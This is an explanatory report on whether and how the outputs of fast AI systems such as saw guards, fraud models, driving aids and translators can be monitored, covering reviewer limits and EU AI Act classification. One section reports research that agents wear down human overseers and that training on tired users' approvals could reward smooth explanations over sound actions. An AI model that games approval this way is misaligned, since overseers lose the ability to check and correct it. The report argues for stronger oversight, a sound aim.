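# Monitoring the Outputs of Real-Time AI Systems When No Human Can Keep Up

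## What real-time outputs are and what it means to monitor them

A real-time AI system is software that learned its task from examples instead of following hand-written rules (machine learning). Its output has to arrive by a deadline and takes effect immediately or almost immediately. Payment networks, carmakers and machine builders run such systems. Output monitoring means that a person or a machine checks every output, or a sample of them, while the system is in use.

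Some owners of real-time systems don't monitor outputs at all. They usually argue that nobody could read the outputs fast enough and that little depends on them. They may be right about some systems. To judge which ones, readers need a rough sense of the speeds involved and a few terms.

The definition requires both a deadline and an output that takes effect before anyone could check it. The second condition makes monitoring difficult. A bank that computes credit scores overnight has a deadline, but if its loan officers don't act on the scores until the next week, they have time to look for odd ones.

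### Four systems at different speeds

Safety systems on sliding table saws must act quickly because operators work with their hands very close to the blade. The German manufacturer Altendorf sells a saw with cameras pointed at the work area and software that searches the images for human hands. When the software detects a hand near the blade, the saw drops the blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second, according to IFA (2024), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, which tested the design. Altendorf's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* gives hand speeds of 0.2 metres per second for slow work and up to 2.0 for a typical slip. At those speeds, a hand 20 centimetres from the blade reaches it in one second during slow work and in as little as a tenth of a second during a slip.

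A payment-fraud score has a similar deadline and a far larger volume. Stripe's fraud model, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to the company's *How we built it*. Mastercard's *Risk decisioning* gives a time of 125 milliseconds for one of the company's scores. Mastercard's scoring draws on more than 143 billion transactions a year, according to its *Transaction Fraud Decisioning for Issuers* (2025). That is an average of about 4,500 a second.

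Automated driving functions have to respond as quickly as conditions on the road change. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of emergency braking. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for another moving vehicle, so the software has to tell the two apart. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 14 metres for every second the software takes to do this.

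Live speech translation can lag a few seconds behind the speaker before conversation becomes awkward. A wrong word takes effect when the listener hears it, and it matters more when a patient is telling a doctor about an allergy than when a tourist is ordering lunch.

The time to harm is the time between a wrong output and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented. It is separate from the deadline, which is when the output has to arrive. At the saw, a hand that the software fails to detect may be a tenth of a second from injury. A fraudulent card payment can go through in 100 milliseconds, but if the shop doesn't send the goods until a day later, cancelling the order before then prevents the loss. If the thief bought a digital gift card, the time to harm is only seconds. People often assume that a short deadline means a short time to harm.

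### Outputs, software health and human oversight

Practitioners and researchers use the word "monitoring" for several activities. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, sorts these into six categories, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Two of the categories are easy to confuse. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and includes output monitoring. Operational monitoring checks whether the infrastructure provides consistent service, by tracking response times, crashes and downtime.

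An owner can have excellent operational monitoring without any output monitoring. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a system that scores payments for signs of money laundering, sets a deadline of 200 milliseconds. In repeated runs on one machine, the 99th-percentile processing time ranged from 3.6 to 8.0 milliseconds, depending on what else the machine was doing. These times are good, but a scorer that passed every laundered payment could be just as fast.

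Human oversight is one form of monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when the risks call for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned people to the role and trained them, so a shop assistant who happens to notice a strange refusal is not exercising oversight. Intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it, so someone who watches fraud scores but cannot stop a payment does not qualify either. The case for leaving monitoring out goes wrong largely because it treats human oversight as the only form of monitoring.

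Monitoring a fraud model means checking the model's own output, the score that lets a payment through or stops it. This can be confusing because the model already screens payments, just as a saw's camera system screens a work area. An owner asked who monitors the fraud model may sincerely answer that the model *is* the monitoring, but a model does not check its scores merely by producing them.

### Who checks, and when

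Checks on a system's outputs differ in who or what does the checking and when it happens. The checker can be a person on the spot, a second system, or a reviewer who reads the records later. The check can happen before the output takes effect, after it takes effect but before it does harm, or after any harm is done. For the approval of a card payment in an online shop, the checks might look like this.

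| When | A person | A second system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output takes effect | An analyst looks at the payment before the shop accepts it | A fixed rule refuses any payment above a set sum, whatever the score |
| Before harm is done | Shop staff look over the order before the goods leave | A program holds the orders when one card suddenly buys from many shops |
| Afterwards | A reviewer reads a sample of last month's approvals | A program recalculates the error rate as customers' disputes come in |

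Not every system has all six. For the saw, the middle row barely exists because the injury follows the wrong output so closely, and only a machine can fit in the top row. The fraud score has a 200-millisecond deadline and the scorer needs only 8 milliseconds, so a second program has plenty of time to run in the top row. Whether a person could ever fit there depends on measured human reaction and reading times.

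Checks in the bottom row come too late for the payment or the hand in question, but they can help prevent the next harm. Gaube and colleagues include such checks in their account of human oversight, which has at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or halt single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-drafted report on a patient. In the systemic layer, developers examine the system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. Work on aggregate data can run over days or weeks, without anyone having to keep up with the machine.

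Even practitioners have not settled how often to check. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor, and when, among the field's open questions, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

### What a checker has to go on

To judge an output wrong, someone has to know the right answer, which engineers call the ground truth. It is usually unavailable when the model produces the output, because nobody would need the model if the right answer were already known.

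Sometimes the truth about whether an output was correct turns up later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. In other cases the truth never turns up. When a fraud model blocks a payment, no later dispute can show whether the block was right, because the payment never happened. Similarly, nobody writes down the correct version of a machine-translated conversation.

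A checker cannot rely on the model's own confidence to decide which outputs to stop. Neural networks, the kind of model behind most camera and speech systems, can give wrong outputs with high confidence, as Ferreira and colleagues point out.

An owner can sometimes create some ground truth by testing the system on a case where the correct answer is known in advance. When an operator starts the camera-equipped saw, the system has to detect both of the operator's hands, or the blade will not start. The test is sensible and takes little effort, but it is narrow. IFA describes its sole purpose as finding out whether the system can recognise the operators' hands on that day.

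A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a wrong output that it lets through, and a false alarm is a correct output that it rejects. When a model is rarely wrong, even a low false-alarm rate can produce as many false alarms as there are wrong outputs. Stripe's 2023 figures for Radar illustrate this, although Radar is a model that screens payments, not a monitor of such a model. Fraud made up about 1 payment in 1,000, and Radar wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would wrongly block about 999 legitimate payments.

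How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on the safe state, a condition into which someone or something can put the system so that a wrong output does no harm. The saw has a very good safe state, because nobody gets cut with the blade under the table, and the operator can resume shortly afterwards with saw and wood undamaged. Altendorf still enlarged its image database to reduce unintentional activations, which Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) calls a key factor for everyday acceptance. Finding a safe state for a car is harder. A car that stopped for every object its sensors picked up would hardly be usable, and standing still in a traffic lane is not obviously safe.

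Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or surroundings that makes it less accurate than when its makers tested it. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures starts to miss people when they put on winter coats. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that, in general, learning methods allow more errors on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones, so errors multiply when rare cases become common. Some drift doesn't show in the inputs. Solozobov added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 card transactions and tested indicators that work without ground truth. The indicators detected drift in every test where the inputs had changed, but in none where only the link between inputs and fraud had changed.

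### The argument for leaving monitoring out

With these terms in place, the owner's reasoning fits in three lines:

> No human can watch these outputs.
> The application is low-risk.
> Therefore no output monitoring is needed.

The first premise, about what people can do, looks obviously true for 4,500 payments a second, at least if "watch" means reading every payment before it takes effect. It is much less obvious for a translator with a lag of several seconds, or for an order that sits in a warehouse overnight.

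The second premise should be about harm. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when that risk is below what society will tolerate. By this definition, "low-risk" is a finding that could be wrong, but in organisations it is more often a label, a formal decision that an application falls below the level at which a law, standard or internal policy requires monitoring. That decision can depend on things other than the size of the hazard. Nobody classed the saw as low-risk, but it illustrates the same problem with labels. IFA assessed its camera system as an assistance system rather than a protective device, because a protective device would have required proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, which no one can provide for a machine-learning system. The blade is equally dangerous under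 either classification, and the ordinary blade guard has to stay on.

Even a correct classification removes only a duty to monitor and does not settle whether monitoring would be worthwhile. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops were still asking whether monitoring should depend on risk level at all, and when an AI feature in a commercial product becomes marginal enough to go unmonitored.

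The fact that people cannot do the checking is not evidence that checking is unnecessary. The owner reaches that conclusion by assuming, without saying so, that monitoring can only mean a person watching each output before it takes effect, which leaves nothing to consider when this is impossible. That kind of monitoring is only one of the six boxes in the table of checks on a card payment.

Testing starts with the first premise, which is the quickest to check because it mostly requires a few timing measurements. The low-risk premise comes second and takes longer, because one has to find out how the application got its classification and whether that classification is justified. Owners also give other reasons for not monitoring, including cost, and these need to be addressed before the hidden step is tested. The hidden step comes last because testing it means examining what each remaining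 check would catch and what it would cost.

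## Whether a person could check the output in time

To stop a wrong output from doing harm, a person has to notice that it is wrong, decide what to do and do it, all before the harm becomes unavoidable. Written as a time budget:

> time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Response time runs from when the system produces the output until the person's action has worked. The time to notice therefore includes any wait before somebody looks at the output. If a driver has to brake to avoid a lorry, the response time includes the time the car takes to slow down enough to miss it, not just the time the driver takes to press the pedal.

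For many systems, rough figures settle the matter.

| Wrong output | Time to harm | Could a person step in? |
|---|---|---|
| The saw's software misses a slipping hand | About 0.1 seconds | No |
| A fraud model approves a stolen card for a digital gift card | Seconds | Hardly ever |
| A translator drops the word "not" from a patient's answer about an allergy | Minutes, until the doctor gives the drug | Yes, if someone in the room knows both languages |
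| A fraud model approves an order that ships the next day | About a day | Yes, if somebody gets to it |

In the translation case, the doctor has plenty of time to correct the mistake, but neither the doctor nor the patient can tell there is one. Automated driving is harder to judge because the time a driver needs to respond and the time available are both a matter of seconds.

### A driver asked to take over

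Some cars let the driver watch a film while they drive themselves under set conditions. When such a car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which the studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Four manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers give a mean of 1.14 seconds, but Liang and colleagues warn that times from simulators and from real cars can differ substantially.

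A time limit based on the mean also leaves slower drivers without enough time, because most drivers respond quickly but a minority take far longer. Traffic can also affect how long drivers take. The 2025 preprint of *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* lists an experiment in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

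Suppose a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour prompts its driver to take over when it is 200 metres from a stationary lorry. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* calculates the time available by subtracting a safe distance from the distance to the hazard and dividing the result by the speed. With a safe distance of 20 metres, the driver has 5.4 seconds to react, take hold of the controls and steady the car.

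A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds is 109 metres from the lorry and has to slow down at about 5 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it. This is already an emergency, because *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, treats a collision as imminent when braking more gently than that cannot prevent it. A driver who takes four seconds needs 8.3 metres per second squared, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. A driver who takes five seconds and only brakes will hit the lorry.

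So the time a driver takes to first touch the controls is only part of the time budget. Liang and colleagues compared takeover times in the literature with the time budgets that researchers recommend, and found that the recommendations add an average of six seconds to a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 290 metres in those 8.65 seconds.

Road data show that some of the extra time passes after the system switches off. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars steered and controlled speed under the driver's supervision. In 2,031 of the takeovers they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these cases they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would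 take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average.

All the takeover times above are measured from a request to take over. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with takeover times 64.7 per cent shorter. But a system can ask for help only when it detects that it needs help. If a car's software mistakes an overturned lorry for empty road, the mistake won't trigger an alert, and errors like this are the ones that most need a check.

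*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested two production cars on a closed track. Both cars steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. Neither issued a takeover request. When a car was about to drift out of its lane on a bend, a lane-departure warning came 0.42 to 0.79 seconds beforehand. At 60 kilometres an hour, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, and the test drivers had to take over unprompted. Li and colleagues put the minimum warning for a braking takeover at 4.12 seconds. This is the sum of a 2.72-second average from the literature and the 1.40 seconds that remained before impact, on average, when their drivers took over from a car that had missed the obstacle. The drivers were young and experienced and knew what was coming, so an ordinary driver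 probably needs longer.

One of the real accidents behind the tests shows that a driver can react quickly and still have too little time to avoid a crash. In October 2022 a car under automated control left a Chinese motorway at 111 kilometres an hour and did not slow down for the curve of the exit ramp. Its automatic steering switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before the crash. The driver was braking and steering by 0.75 seconds before the crash, so the reaction took at most 1.65 seconds, well under the 2.72-second average. The car still hit the guardrail at 87 kilometres an hour.

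Engineers and regulators also plan for drivers who don't respond in time. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the lane-keeping system to carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as coming to a stop, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers lay back at 45 degrees, some with permission to sleep, and had 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped itself.

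### Two million outputs a day

Even when an order can wait a whole day for review, a reviewer may never see it because there are too many to check. Suppose a system produces two million outputs a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each. Checking them all would take about 5,556 hours a day, or 694 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers also need breaks. If they read for six hours of each shift, the owner needs 926 of them on duty each day, and more on the payroll to cover weekends and illness. At ten seconds each, checking Mastercard's 143 billion transactions a year would take about 136,000 eight-hour shifts a day, even without breaks.

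Ten seconds per check is an assumption, and the system's owner should replace it with a measured time. Someone who knows both languages can compare a short sentence with its translation in ten seconds, but judging a payment may require looking up the customer's history, which takes minutes.

Having too few reviewers also breaks the time budget, because the time outputs wait in a queue counts as time to notice. With 600 full shifts a day instead of 694, about 272,000 outputs go unread each day. After a week the queue holds 1.9 million, more than those reviewers can read in a day, so orders that ship the next day leave the warehouse before anyone has looked at them.

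Reading a sample takes far less time. One per cent of two million is 20,000 outputs, or 56 hours of reading, which seven people can do in eight hours each. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, the sample will contain about 20 wrong ones, and the reviewers would notice if that number doubled. Sampling does almost nothing for the individual customer, since reviewers never see 99 per cent of the wrong outputs.

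Cost can be a fair objection even when staffing is possible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) deals with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It points out that the cost of effective oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself.

### Whether the person would notice

Suppose there is enough time and staff for a reviewer to spend ten seconds on each output. The reviewer sees 2,880 outputs in eight hours, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, that includes about three wrong ones. After thousands of correct outputs, the reviewer expects the next one to be correct too.

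RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on medical-device software from a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives the example of a partly automated car that might go 100,000 kilometres before it has an accident. By then the driver may trust it too much to take back control in time. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, the driver would have spent 2,000 hours watching the car before the accident. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had this kind of job.

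Psychologists study two weaknesses in human monitoring. The first is that vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines over time. Gaube and colleagues conclude that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and cite a 2025 review by Klein and Feltmate of 75 years of research into the decline. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, which can affect someone who is alert and looking directly at the error.

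In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of participants let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road, according to a Straits Times column, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. One experiment with one kind of car is not enough to estimate a failure rate for other systems, but it does show that a person can be in the driver's seat with working brakes and still not act.

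Wang and Zhou's road data look more encouraging. In the takeovers that involved braking or steering, 65.6 per cent of drivers had begun to act before the system switched off, so many drivers were watching closely enough to step in. But the data include only takeovers, so they can't be used to estimate how often drivers miss an error. Drivers can also see when a vehicle is getting too close, while most reviewers have no such visible cue. A reviewer checking fraud scores, for example, can't tell that a score is wrong just by looking at the number.

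The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Gaube and colleagues cite as evidence that overseers can fail. It pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and reduce it when the AI was better. The experiments are only indirect evidence about real-time monitoring because they measured joint performance on a task, not how well people watch a live system for rare errors. Still, an owner cannot assume that adding a person improves the outcome.

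### Does oversight wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current AI agents fails to support human oversight and also makes people worse at it. An agent keeps asking its user to approve the next step, and after enough requests the user stops reading them. The evidence of whether a step is sound, such as the agent's written reasoning and tool calls, is long and arrives faster than anyone can study it. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and loses the skill needed to spot a mistake. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct once it had passed its automatic tests.

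Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the damage could spread through training. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards smooth explanations over sound actions. They present this as a risk and don't report that researchers have measured it in a deployed agent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. The difference between the tasks is the strongest part of this reply. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker, since much of it comes from users' own reports and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in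 people who wrote essays with a language model. To the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, Mitchell and colleagues reply that these help, but that a tired person still has to read the explanations, and a wrong explanation can make a wrong output more convincing.

Their remedies include compulsory breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. These work much better for a team reviewing held payments than for a driver with five seconds. They also take time. If recording a judgement first raises the reading time from ten seconds to twenty, the 694 shifts become 1,389. An owner with a fixed staff therefore has to choose between better checks and more checks.

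Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to repair human oversight, so an owner cannot cite them as a reason to stop monitoring. Their work does give the owner a reason to measure how well reviewers perform. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of doing so. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects overseers of high-risk systems to keep in mind. Or researchers can have overseers watch the system for a set period and count how many wrong outputs they catch. The checklist is cheap, but an overseer can pass every item on it and still miss most errors. The experiment measures directly whether overseers catch errors, but it takes expertise and money, and its result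 may not hold for another system or team.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the real outputs, which is a cheaper test. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the owner can estimate that they miss about three in ten real ones, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot. The owner should repeat the test late in the shift.

### When it is safer without the person

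Letting a person intervene sometimes makes the system more dangerous. The RAPS chapter gives the example of a learning robot for eye surgery. A surgeon who interrupts a fast, precise movement may not know exactly where the instrument is or what the robot has sensed, and may not be able to decide quickly enough what to do instead. The chapter concludes that safety may require taking the human out of immediate control.

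This is a serious argument, and it fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. But the manufacturer needs evidence that its particular robot does better alone than with a surgeon who can override it, including in the unusual cases where the robot is most likely to fail. The RAPS chapter itself warns that automation can erode skills and may require more training than manual work does.

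The chapter still recommends continuous oversight when no surgeon is controlling the robot, along with regular reviews of its performance for both individual patients and groups of patients. An owner who cites the eye-surgery robot as a precedent for removing the person has to carry out these reviews too.

Keeping a reviewer for appearance's sake is worse than openly removing them. The Straits Times column cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. If the time budget shows that a reviewer could not have stopped a payment, naming that reviewer as the safeguard does not protect anyone, except perhaps the owner.

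### What people can still do

Someone who can't check individual outputs can still set limits in advance, watch totals and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for some systems, especially those in which several AI models interact. They suggest that such systems may also need guardrails that people build in before deployment. One such limit is a fixed ceiling on payments that applies whatever the fraud score. People can take a week to agree on the ceiling, because a program then applies it in well under a millisecond.

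Owners can also give people more time to check. In Gaube and colleagues' example of air traffic control, AI tools forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, so a controller has time to question a forecast before any aircraft is in danger. Controllers need the early warning because aircraft can't stop in mid-air while they decide. A shop can similarly hold expensive orders for a few hours, but doing this with a digital gift card means keeping the customer waiting.

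A person overseeing a system in real time can watch an aggregate figure, such as the share of payments the model has blocked in the past five minutes, instead of checking each output. If that share jumps from 0.2 to 4 per cent, something is probably wrong. The person then has to act on the whole system, which may mean switching to a simpler set of rules.

The time budget also applies here. A system with two million outputs a day produces about 23 a second, so if someone needs ten minutes to notice the jump, call a colleague and switch the model off, about 14,000 more outputs will have gone out. That may be tolerable for wrongly blocked payments, since customers can try again, but it may not be for outputs that nobody can take back. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the same point about emergency stop switches and rollback (returning a system to an earlier state), which may not help once an agent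 has done something irreversible. In such cases, a program should stop the system as soon as the total crosses a limit, and a person should decide when to restart it.

The systemic layer works more slowly. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI system that scores recorded job interviews and may perform worse when the sound is poor or the applicant's first language isn't English. A hiring manager looking at one applicant's score may miss this, but a technician can find it by comparing scores across groups of applicants, and can then stop the scoring. For a translation system, an engineer might play the same role by checking a monthly sample and finding that errors have doubled in one language.

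People in the compliance layer have the authority to act when the others don't. In the interview example, compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is unfair treatment and can have the scoring stopped. That authority matters because the engineers who find a fault may work for managers who would rather keep the system running.

### What a failed time budget proves

A finding that a person could not check the output in time applies only to a particular checker at a particular moment. It depends on how quickly people react, how much they can read in a day and how long they stay alert. These limits do not apply to a second program, and they do not prevent a person from reading last week's records.

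An owner who has done the calculation can therefore record, often with good reason, that no person can check the outputs before they take effect. To conclude that no monitoring is needed, the owner must also show that wrong outputs would do too little harm to be worth catching by any means. The only support for this in the argument is the claim that the application is low-risk.

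## How an application comes to be classed as low-risk and which monitoring duties then fall away

When an owner in Europe calls an application low-risk, it usually means that somebody checked it against the tests for the high-risk class and concluded that it met none of them. European law has no class called "low-risk". The EU AI Act bans a few practices, sets detailed rules for high-risk systems and requires some others, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI. Everything else falls into a bottom tier of minimal or no risk, which the Act leaves unregulated, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

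The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, normally makes the first decision about whether an application is low-risk. National authorities supervise these assessments and can overrule one later. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and a bank that builds its own fraud model is both provider and deployer.

The most detailed guide to the tests is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission published it for comment on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called it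 a draft on 12 November, so its examples may change.

### What the high-risk class requires

Five of the Act's duties for high-risk systems either are a form of monitoring or make monitoring possible.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The system records events automatically, and whoever controls the logs keeps them for at least six months |
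| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer assigns competent people to do so |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | The deployer watches how the system operates, and suspends it and tells the provider if it presents a risk |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | The provider collects and analyses performance data for as long as the system is in use |
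| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, as a rule within 15 days |

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override or ignore an output, and stop the system. It does not require a person to approve every output. The oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, and in most cases requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other systems can comply however fast they produce outputs, as long as people can follow what the system is doing and stop it.

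The five duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the Act, the owner of any other system need not keep logs, assign anyone to watch it or check how often it is wrong. Other laws still apply, including data protection and product safety law, and EU trading rules require investment firms to monitor their trading algorithms in real time.

None of the five duties is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament, only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital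 Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the remaining standards, so companies shouldn't plan on a further extension. The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties because of when their model was first sold. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a lift controller before 2 August 2028, for example, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An owner who is told that the AI Act requires no monitoring of a system should therefore ask whether this is because the system is low-risk or because of the date of first sale.

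### AI in products

Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. The European Commission counts a product as requiring this assessment even if the manufacturer can avoid it by following official standards. If the law lets a manufacturer certify a product entirely on its own, its AI is not high-risk under this article, even if it has a safety function.

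An AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever the provider intended. The provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising show what it intended. Determining what a failure would do requires studying the system's design and the ways it can go wrong, which takes more work and leaves the provider less control over the answer.

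Software may be a safety component even if its provider did not intend it to be one. The Commission gives the example of software that decides when lift doors close and whether something is in the way. The provider may only have wanted the lift to run efficiently, but doors that close at the wrong moment can injure someone.

Software meant to save energy may or may not be a safety component, depending on what its failure could cause. Software that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a software fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that sets heating schedules from a household's habits is not one if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill. The Commission adds that a smart thermostat is a safety component if its failure could endanger health, and it asks manufacturers to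 consider children and vulnerable users. A heating schedule that fails in winter in a frail person's flat might be such a case.

For this test, a failure can be a miss, a false alarm, drift, a loss of service or an output that comes too late. For example, a lift controller has failed if it detects an arm between the doors only after they have closed on it. The danger must be more than theoretical and must concern health, safety or property. The Commission excludes purely financial loss, damage to a reputation and mere inconvenience.

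The July 2026 amendments added a similar distinction to the Act. AI that serves only convenience, automation, performance or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't take the gas-combustion software out of the class by advertising it as an energy-saving feature.

IFA calls the camera-equipped table saw an assistance system, but that label wouldn't determine how the Act classifies it, because the European Commission holds that the Act's definition of a safety component is independent of the definitions in other laws. One of the Commission's examples of a safety component is a vision system that stops or slows a robot when a person enters its cell. Cameras that make a saw drop its blade to protect a hand do much the same job, so they are probably a safety component too.

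The Commission also counts AI that supervises another safety system as having a safety function. An owner who adds a learned monitor to a safety system will therefore probably have to classify the monitor too. A monitor that only applies simple, fixed rules written by people avoids this, because such software is generally not an AI system under the Act.

### Machines, cars and aircraft

A product can be high-risk under the Act without the Act's monitoring duties applying to it. Annex I divides product safety laws into two sections. The Act's requirements apply to products under Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, although the Commission can limit some of them where a product law already gives equal protection. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and each industry's own legislation sets the requirements.

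The European Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a car that steers unexpectedly could cause a collision. But Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the carmaker, which instead has to follow vehicle rules such as UN Regulation No. 157. Carmakers also sort hazards into risk classes of their own. According to the recitals of the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the laws in Section B will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include logging and human oversight but not post-market monitoring.

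The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components for aircraft. This gives the Commission more freedom than if it had to copy the requirements.

The amendments also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, human oversight, post-market monitoring and incident reports. A saw manufacturer will therefore find its monitoring duties in the Machinery Regulation, and lawyers who check only the AI Act could wrongly conclude that it has none.

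### Uses on the Annex III list

An application that isn't part of a regulated product is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the list in Annex III. The list covers particular uses in eight areas, including biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services. A use that isn't on the list is not classed as high-risk, however much harm it could do, unless the Commission adds it.

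Annex III includes software that scores people's creditworthiness, but it expressly excepts software that detects financial fraud, such as payment-fraud models. Its law-enforcement area also does not necessarily cover private companies that look for crime. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm's system is outside that area because the firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police.

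A fraud model is outside the high-risk class because of its purpose, and nobody had to show that its mistakes are rare or harmless. A model that wrongly blocks 1,000 payments in a million gets the same classification as one that wrongly blocks ten.

Whether live translation is classed as high-risk depends heavily on the setting. The Commission lists a real-time translation tool as high-risk when transport staff need it to communicate between a control centre and drivers, because it contributes to the safety of public transport. The same software on a tourist's phone is not on the list. Translation between a doctor and a patient doesn't appear to be on it either, although a mistake about an allergy could kill the patient. The software might still be high-risk if its maker sold it as a medical device.

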